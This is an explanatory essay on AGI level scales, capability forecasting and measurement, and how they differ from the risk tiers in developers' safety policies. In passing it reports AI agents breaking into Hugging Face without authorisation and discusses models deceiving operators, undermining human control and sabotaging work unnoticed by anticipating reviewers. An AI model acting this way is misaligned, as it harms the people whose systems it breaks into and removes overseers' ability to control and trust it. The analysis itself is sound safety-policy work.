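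Legg and Hassabis now both seem to predict AGI in 2028, but they may mean different things by the term. In January Hassabis defined AGI as a system with *all* human cognitive abilities, including those of an Einstein or a Picasso, and also required physical skill. That goes beyond Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's figures put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. That is at least two years later than Hassabis expects it, assuming he still uses his January definition.

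Percentile levels also let forecasters check their estimates for consistency. Any system that reaches Expert AGI on Google DeepMind's scale has also reached Competent AGI, so Expert AGI can't be more likely than Competent AGI by a given date. A forecaster who gives Competent AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and Expert AGI a 50% chance is implying an 83% chance (50/60) that Expert AGI arrives by 2030 if Competent AGI does. If the forecaster finds that too high, one of the estimates has to change. The check doesn't work for OpenAI's ladder, because a system can be an Innovator without being a dependable Agent.

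Few published forecasts use Google DeepMind's levels or OpenAI's, but some use stages of their own. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The weaker system must pass four tests, including school-leavers' mathematics and an old Atari game. The stronger one must also assemble a model car, so poor robot dexterity could keep that question open for years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do every digital task. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses the same milestones and puts the chance of the first milestone arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

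Forecasts can still be inconsistent when a question is split. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should have been close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

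The best argument for stages is that forecasts about them can be scored soon enough for forecasters to learn from the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. He could make these comparisons in 2026 only because people had made claims about the near future, whereas a forecast of AGI by 2040 could not yet be scored.

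### Steady progress seen through percentiles

The case against levels starts with a simple calculation. Suppose the ability of skilled adults at some task follows a bell curve, and a system starts two standard deviations below their median and improves by half a standard deviation every year.

| Year | Standard deviations from the median | Percentile | Percentile points gained | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
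| 0 | −2.0 | 2 | | Emerging |
| 1 | −1.5 | 7 | 4 | Emerging |
| 2 | −1.0 | 16 | 9 | Emerging |
| 3 | −0.5 | 31 | 15 | Emerging |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 19 | Competent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 69 | 19 | Competent |
| 6 | 1.0 | 84 | 15 | Competent |
| 7 | 1.5 | 93 | 9 | Expert |
| 8 | 2.0 | 98 | 4 | Expert |
| 9 | 2.5 | 99.4 | 2 | Exceptional |

The system improves at the same rate throughout, but neither of the last two columns shows that. The percentile rises slowly at first, fastest around the median, and slowly again after that, while the level stays the same for four years and then rises three times in the next five. The climb from Competent to Expert takes 2.6 years because the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median. Reaching the 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above the median, takes only another 2.1 years, so an observer could easily conclude that progress was speeding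 up.

The same observer might then announce that it had stalled, because "better than all humans" has no fixed position on a bell curve. Its position, and therefore the forecast date for Level 5, depends heavily on how many people are in the comparison. The best person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which the system reaches a year and a half after becoming Exceptional. The best in a million is at about 4.8, which it reaches nearly five years after. The best of everyone alive is at about 6.3, which it reaches after eight years, although nobody knows whether a bell curve describes ability that far out.

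A general system can also jump levels. If it is at the 95th percentile on nine abilities but the 20th on memory, it counts as Emerging under a rule based on the lowest score. One new memory system could then move it straight to Expert AGI, skipping Competent.

Scales named after stages of human life can lead to a related mistake. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", then projecting AGI by 2027 from "straight lines". School grades are spaced by age, so they don't show that the gap in ability between a preschooler and a schoolchild equals the gap between a schoolchild and a teenager. Aschenbrenner's date may still prove right, especially as most recent forecasts have been too slow, but the comparison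 to school grades isn't evidence for it.

### What grouping loses

Cutting a continuous quantity into groups weakens its measured correlation with other quantities. In 1983 the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated that splitting a bell-shaped variable at its middle, and recording only "high" or "low", reduces its correlation with any other quantity to about 80% of the true value. If ability and computing power had a correlation of 0.9, for example, a researcher who knew only whether each system's ability was above the median would find about 0.72. The share of variation that the variable can explain falls to 64% of its original value.

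Extra levels reduce the loss. With cut-offs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, the share retained rises from 64% to about 76% if the systems are spread out as people are and each level gets the best possible numerical score. Most of the remaining loss is among systems below the median, which Google DeepMind's scale groups together as Emerging. This is a problem for forecasters because Morris and colleagues put every general system they graded at that level.

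Putting things into labelled categories also affects how people see them. In 1963 Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes showed people eight lines that increased in length by equal steps. When the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the difference between the longest A line and the shortest B line. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found a similar effect in 1994 when they asked people to estimate typical temperatures on different days. The estimates differed more between two dates in different months than between two dates equally far apart in the same month.

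Nobody in these experiments was forecasting AI progress, and the effect could be larger or smaller for AI. But temperature changes gradually through the year, much like the steadily improving system in the table. If people see a jump in temperature between 31 March and 1 April, they will probably see a jump in ability when a developer announces that its model has moved from Competent to Expert.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

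Researchers have long argued about whether language models' abilities really jump suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent" abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. For instance, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues stressed that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

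Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent. Its chance of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is

P = p^L

If token errors are independent, raising a model's chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80% raises its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right from 0.1% to only 11%. Raising the per-token chance from 80% to 99% brings the chance of a correct answer to 90%. Smooth improvement on each token therefore looks like years of failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the curves became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under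 two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match. Using an all-or-nothing score, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks as well.

Wei answered that exact matches are often what matters, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They found that performance on some tests was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. This happened even when they used continuous scores, so the scoring method can't explain every jump.

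Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he proposes comparing models by log-perplexity, another name for the same kind of loss. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that striking results in mathematics would begin at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and says that nobody anywhere had foreseen which abilities would appear at which values.

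Pachocki's account doesn't settle the dispute. It covers only a few models, and OpenAI also trained them differently after the prediction stage. Schaeffer and colleagues could still attribute the sudden breakthroughs to all-or-nothing scoring, since one false step can invalidate a proof. Either way, forecasters face much the same problem, because a model's loss may fall smoothly while the date on which it first proves a famous theorem remains very hard to predict.

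Levels are all-or-nothing scores. A system can move from Competent to Expert by improving only slightly, such as from the 89th percentile to the 90th. The move is poor evidence of a breakthrough, though it could matter a great deal to a hospital that accepts only Expert systems.

### Can a continuous index measure speed?

The obvious alternative is to track a number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

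score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can use overlapping benchmarks to compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. Epoch set the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

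With such an index, people can check whether progress is accelerating, which they can't do with levels. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and used the company's own version of the index. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

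Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with only public models, one could argue that there was a single step up when Claude Mythos appeared and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. When METR included unreleased models, the trend line became steeper instead. So a continuous measure does not by itself settle whether progress jumped once or accelerated. Outsiders also can't examine all the evidence, since METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

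Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to all such claims about speed. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores usually put models in the right order, but a small rise in score can mean a large gain in capability, or the reverse. In Lewis's example, going from no scientific breakthroughs to occasional ones would transform science, while later improvements in the success rate would matter much less.

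Suppose four yearly models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on an index, so progress appears steady. If the capability people care about is proportional to the square of the index, the yearly gains are 2,100, 2,300 and 2,500, and progress seems to be accelerating. If it is proportional to the square root, progress is slowing down. All three versions rank the models identically, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores which is right. The figure "1.9 times as fast" therefore describes Anthropic's index, and it applies to capability only if equal steps on the index are equally important.

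An index is still less crude than a set of levels. It can separate the 51st percentile from the 89th, and it changes only a little when a model changes a little. But its units are set by convention, just as the borders between levels are.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon uses a unit people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the task took people.

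METR's time horizon overcomes a serious problem with ordinary benchmarks. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on a benchmark, because no test yet exists that is hard enough to challenge them. A horizon can be a minute, a week or a year, so one chart can include both GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and models that write complex programs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

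METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the figures to The Information. If that rate lasts, a 40-hour horizon will grow to about 400 hours in a year and about 4,000 in two, or roughly two years of full-time work. If it instead doubles every seven months, as METR reported for 2019 to 2025, it will reach only about 430 hours in two years. Forecasts based on even a good continuous measure can therefore differ ninefold, depending on which past trend continues.

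Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore describes work whose results are easy to check, which is also the work that developers find easiest to train models on.

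Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. His main evidence is OpenAI's data about its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
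|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents still failed slightly more than half of tasks that would take a person an afternoon, whereas METR's chart suggests that the best models can complete about half of week-long tasks. The greater difficulty of real work explains only part of the gap. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates, its researchers' tasks depend on knowledge of its own systems, and the agents may not have used the same models that METR tested. The type of work also mattered a lot, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

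The required success rate is another cut-off that affects how fast progress appears. Curves like METR's, fitted to the four figures in the table, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises from just 13 minutes or so to about 16. These are rough extrapolations from only two groups of tasks, but they are consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

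Perplexity can mislead forecasters in a similar way. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, though the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step, which perplexity doesn't capture. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that progress had stalled while chatbots became far more capable. Pachocki adds that the lowest achievable perplexity is unknown. As models approach it, perplexity will change less, even if each change brings a larger gain in intelligence.

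### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and which changed the world almost at once. In their view, no particular capability threshold stands out for AGI, and even a very capable system affects the economy only as firms find uses for it, retrain staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity. They expect it to be clear only in retrospect whether a system was transformative. They conclude that businesses and governments should not act on a company's declaration that it has built AGI.

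This is a strong argument against treating one announcement as an event, but a weaker one against forecasting. Recession forecasts are useful even though economists in the United States officially date a recession months after it begins, and its starting point is partly a convention. A threshold can also help people plan even if nothing special happens on the day a system crosses it. For example, a school that trains translators would like to know when AI will match the median translator, even if employers take ten years to respond.

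AI research is the most important possible exception to slow adoption, because a laboratory can use its own model as soon as training finishes. METR estimated that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from the use of AI, though it called the figure very uncertain. If so, AI was already speeding up its own development before anyone agreed that AGI existed. But staff mainly used AI as an assistant, and there was no sudden switch to fully autonomous research. This is evidence against adoption taking decades in this one industry, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no single threshold divides the time before AGI from the time after.

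Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think the shared word creates an illusion of agreement, and that a vague goal makes claims hard to refute. They also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when researchers promise a "general" tool and put off deciding what it is for and who should benefit. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They doubt that defining AGI through tests such as ARC, the predecessor of the puzzle games that Astra played, does more good than harm, because developers then chase the top score as they do on other benchmarks. Levels tied to a benchmark could have the same effect.

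Levels partly address the complaint about vagueness, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about AGI into the open. The rest of their case concerns what researchers ought to build. A forecaster can accept all of it, because predicting when a system will reach Expert AGI doesn't endorse that goal. Published forecasts can still influence goals, since a date for the next level gives companies something to race towards.

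### Forecasts that levels can still support

A level works best in a forecast when it is one part of a precise question. A forecaster could ask, "By 31 December 2028, will an AI system on public sale outperform at least 90 of 100 practising contract lawyers at reviewing a fixed set of 200 contracts, in a test run by someone other than its developer?" This question uses the Expert threshold but also specifies the task, the comparison group, the availability, the deadline and the tester. Forecasters who disagree on the answer probably disagree about AI, and not just about what counts as Expert AGI, as they might if asked "Will Expert AGI arrive by 2028?"

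Levels are much less suitable for measuring the speed of AI progress, because their steps are different sizes. A forecaster extrapolating from past progress should use the score the level is based on, and check whether the conclusion still holds with a different scale or success rate.

The score is also worth publishing when the answer to the question is no. A system that outperformed 88 of the 100 lawyers and one that outperformed 55 would both miss the Expert level, which starts at the 90th percentile. If ability rose by half a standard deviation a year, the first system would reach that level in less than three months, and the second in more than two years.

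## How do AGI levels differ from the risk tiers in developers' safety policies?

Risk tiers are thresholds in an AI developer's safety policy. When a model reaches one, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as limiting who can use the model or protecting it from theft. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Because the tiers depend on how dangerous a model is rather than how skilled it is, a model that is mediocre at most tasks can be in the highest tier, and a program that beats every human at chess is in none.

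### Three developers' tiers

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two risk tiers. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI rates each model separately in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

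OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of a High model before the company releases it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This version is from April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. Biosafety levels depend on how dangerous an organism is rather than how sophisticated it is. Laboratories can grow baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes, on an open bench at Level 1, but they need sealed suits or cabinets for the Ebola virus, which has seven genes, at Level 4. The ASLs likewise matched precautions to danger. In 2023 Anthropic placed the leading chatbots at ASL-2.

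Anthropic largely dropped this numbering when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It still calls one set of safeguards its "ASL-3 protections", but it no longer ties each new threshold to a numbered level. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds instead.

| Threshold | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
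| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model that can stand in for the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system with extensive access and responsibility that could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |

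The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, but it does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. GovAI thinks admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but says the benefit depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how competitors react.

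Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, each of which describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody took precautions. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. The April 2026 version, apparently the latest, added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm.

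Google DeepMind uses the word "level" in both its AGI scale and its safety policy, which can be confusing. "Cyber uplift level 1" in the policy means that a model could contribute to severe harm, while Level 1 on the AGI scale is the lowest grade for any AI.

### The two kinds of scale side by side

| | Google DeepMind's AGI levels | OpenAI's tiers | Anthropic's thresholds | Google DeepMind's critical levels |
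|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most cognitive tasks | One area at a time | One threat at a time | One threat at a time |
| Standard | Percentiles of skilled adults | Routes to severe harm | Potential harm, sometimes defined by whom a model could replace | Potential harm; for research, the pace of progress or Google's own research teams |
| Evidence | Results on a set of tasks that nobody has agreed | Capability tests and expert assessments | Tests, plus a written argument about the remaining risk | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and, for research, Google's own progress |
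| What follows | Nothing | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards and published analysis | A risk assessment, a safety case and a recommended level of security |
| Uncertainty | Counts against the higher level | Can count towards the higher tier | Counts towards some thresholds | Alert thresholds leave a margin for it |

An AGI level compares a system with a person, whereas a risk tier for weapons compares what the same person can do with and without the system. Suppose a model answers laboratory questions as well as a virologist at the 30th percentile. It falls short of the Competent level and would be little use to most virologists, but it could greatly help a chemistry graduate who knows no virology. A far better model might add little if the main obstacle were obtaining restricted equipment.

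Developers also need to define "without the system." For its misuse levels, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a model could look harmless merely because last year's model was almost as dangerous.

Evidence for a risk tier has to cover what a model *won't* do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the report's list of threats is complete enough. No single test could establish all eight. An AGI level requires no such argument, since a system reaches a level by performing well on the tasks.

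In either case, the developer usually grades its own model. An outside analysis of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1, also titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Reaching a tier has real consequences, but they are more flexible than the tables suggest. Google DeepMind may accept the risk of releasing a model if comparable models with few safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add little danger. That is reasonable for one decision, but if every company did this, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development plans in eight of twelve policies.

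### Who benefits from the doubt?

A developer that claims an AGI level should show that a system has reached it. Safety policies often reverse this burden of proof, so the developer must show that a model is still below a risk threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. That month, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

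A simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would then do and C the cost of safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

p > C / H

If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $20 billion in harm, they are worth adopting when the probability of that harm is just over 0.1%. Mistakes in grading a model's general ability don't have such unequal consequences, so the same inconclusive test might reasonably leave a model at the lower AGI level but put it in the higher risk tier.

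Google DeepMind applies this caution through alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. The company goes further with its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers do not always assume that it has. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Because of that uncertainty, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

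### Astra is Critical, whether or not it is AGI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring and containment, partly because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It rated Astra Critical in September.

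The dispute that month over Greg Brockman's claim of AGI did not affect the cyber rating. Astra is weak at lasting learning, which could keep it at Emerging AGI on the strictest reading of Google DeepMind's scale. But a model that can find a way into a power company's network is dangerous even if it can't remember last month's conversation.

A model's risk tier doesn't establish its AGI level either. Skill at breaking into computers is no evidence that Astra can run a long negotiation or learn a new job, so Brockman couldn't have used the Critical rating to support his claim.

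The case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company had a clear rule that development needed safeguards, but it probably had to work out many of the details while Astra was already in development.

### Two thresholds in one subject

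Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as reaching its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. Both thresholds concern the same sciences, so a single grade for "biology" would hide the difference.

The risk thresholds differ mainly in whom the model would help and what they lack. Someone with an undergraduate degree may lack knowledge that thousands of scientists have. A well-funded team with recent doctorates has most of that knowledge but lacks expertise that only a few hundred people have. If the field had 100,000 trained scientists, 300 such specialists would be the top 0.3%. A model that could replace one of them would be above the 99th percentile, so in this example the threshold for helping such a team roughly matches Exceptional performance in one narrow field.

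Anthropic's precautions also differ between known and novel weapons. For known weapons, it maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security against theft. For novel weapons, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of requests and give policymakers advice on detecting the most likely threats.

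The verdict on Opus 5.5 depends partly on wording that Anthropic changed four months earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the novel-weapons threshold previously focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for the missing specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that substantially helped such a team without replacing the specialist might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

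### A threshold that no model had reached

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet its threshold for automated research, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing the later statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

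The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes *or expects*. Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below twofold, so waiting for a conclusive measurement could have meant acting late.

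An AGI level describes a system that someone can test, so a company can't be rated "Expert AGI" for a model it expects to build next year. A safety policy can reasonably take expected models into account, because precautions such as secure computing clusters take time to build. Anthropic had already completed one of the measures planned for this threshold. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Its goal was to make the system at least as good at this as all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

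On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to an incident.

### Attempts to join the scales

Morris and colleagues expect the dangers of AI to change as systems reach higher AGI levels. Below Expert AGI, they think most risks come from people misusing AI, deliberately or by accident. At Expert AGI, they expect serious job displacement. They think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, where a system might deceive its operators to pursue a badly specified goal. They also warn that if AI advances through the levels faster than diplomats can respond, the first country with superintelligence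 could gain a dangerous military advantage.

This list is useful for thinking about society as a whole, but its predictions aren't backed by tests, and they fit the events of 2026 poorly. That year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, although their general abilities were probably still well below Exceptional. Morris and colleagues said only that human actions were *more* likely to cause harm at lower levels, so one incident doesn't refute them. But it does show that a laboratory should guard against its own agents before they reach a high general level.

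"Levels of AGI" also proposes including tasks matched to Anthropic's safety levels in a benchmark for AGI. One round of testing could then reveal both a system's general level and any dangerous skills. The paper acknowledges that a public benchmark might help malicious developers train models for those skills, but it leans towards including the tasks, in isolated test environments, because most such skills also have good uses.

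Results on the dangerous tasks would need separate reporting. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were dangerous, a model that went from failing all 10 to passing all 10 would raise its overall pass rate by only one percentage point. Its AGI level would probably stay the same even though its risk had greatly increased.

The 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues links the scales more loosely. It covers systems up to Exceptional AGI but does not use that level to trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework refers readers to the plan for possible safeguards against misuse and misalignment, but uses its own critical levels to determine when a model needs them. This division is sensible because researchers can use a general level to see how capable a system their methods must eventually handle. A method that relies on people checking a model's work, for example, may fail once the model outperforms 99%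 of them.

### Can a general level guide safeguards?

Narrow systems provide the clearest argument against using AGI levels as risk tiers. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had changed the objective of a program for designing medicines, and that it then proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Proposing a molecule is far easier than making one, so the result doesn't prove that the program gave anyone a weapon. But the program had no general abilities, so a policy that applied only to general systems would not have covered it. By contrast, the chess program Stockfish has the highest possible performance rating and needs no safeguards.

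A general level is also little help in choosing safeguards. A security team that knows only that a model is rated "Expert AGI" can't tell whether to block questions about chemistry, restrict an agent's access to the internet or guard the model against foreign spies.

Some dangers, by contrast, require many abilities at once. A system might have to understand its situation, plan over a long period, write convincing explanations and predict what reviewers will check in order to sabotage its developer's work unnoticed. A system that excelled at three of these but was hopeless at the fourth would probably fail. Replacing all of a company's researchers requires even greater breadth. These risks are likely to grow as systems become more general, even if no single skill looks alarming.

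Lists of specific dangers can also omit some risks. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. The same highly persuasive model could therefore reach a critical level at Google DeepMind and no tier at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects more broadly that OpenAI's approach covers only threats that someone has already named. Each threat must also be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual mass unemployment would fail that last test, although it is one of the main risks that Morris and colleagues associate with Expert AGI.

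General levels are therefore more useful for deciding when to look for new dangers than for choosing safeguards. If a model rises from Emerging to Competent on a broad benchmark, its developer could search every area for threats again, including those where earlier models had seemed harmless. The developer should also investigate any large jump in a narrow skill, even if the general level has not changed.
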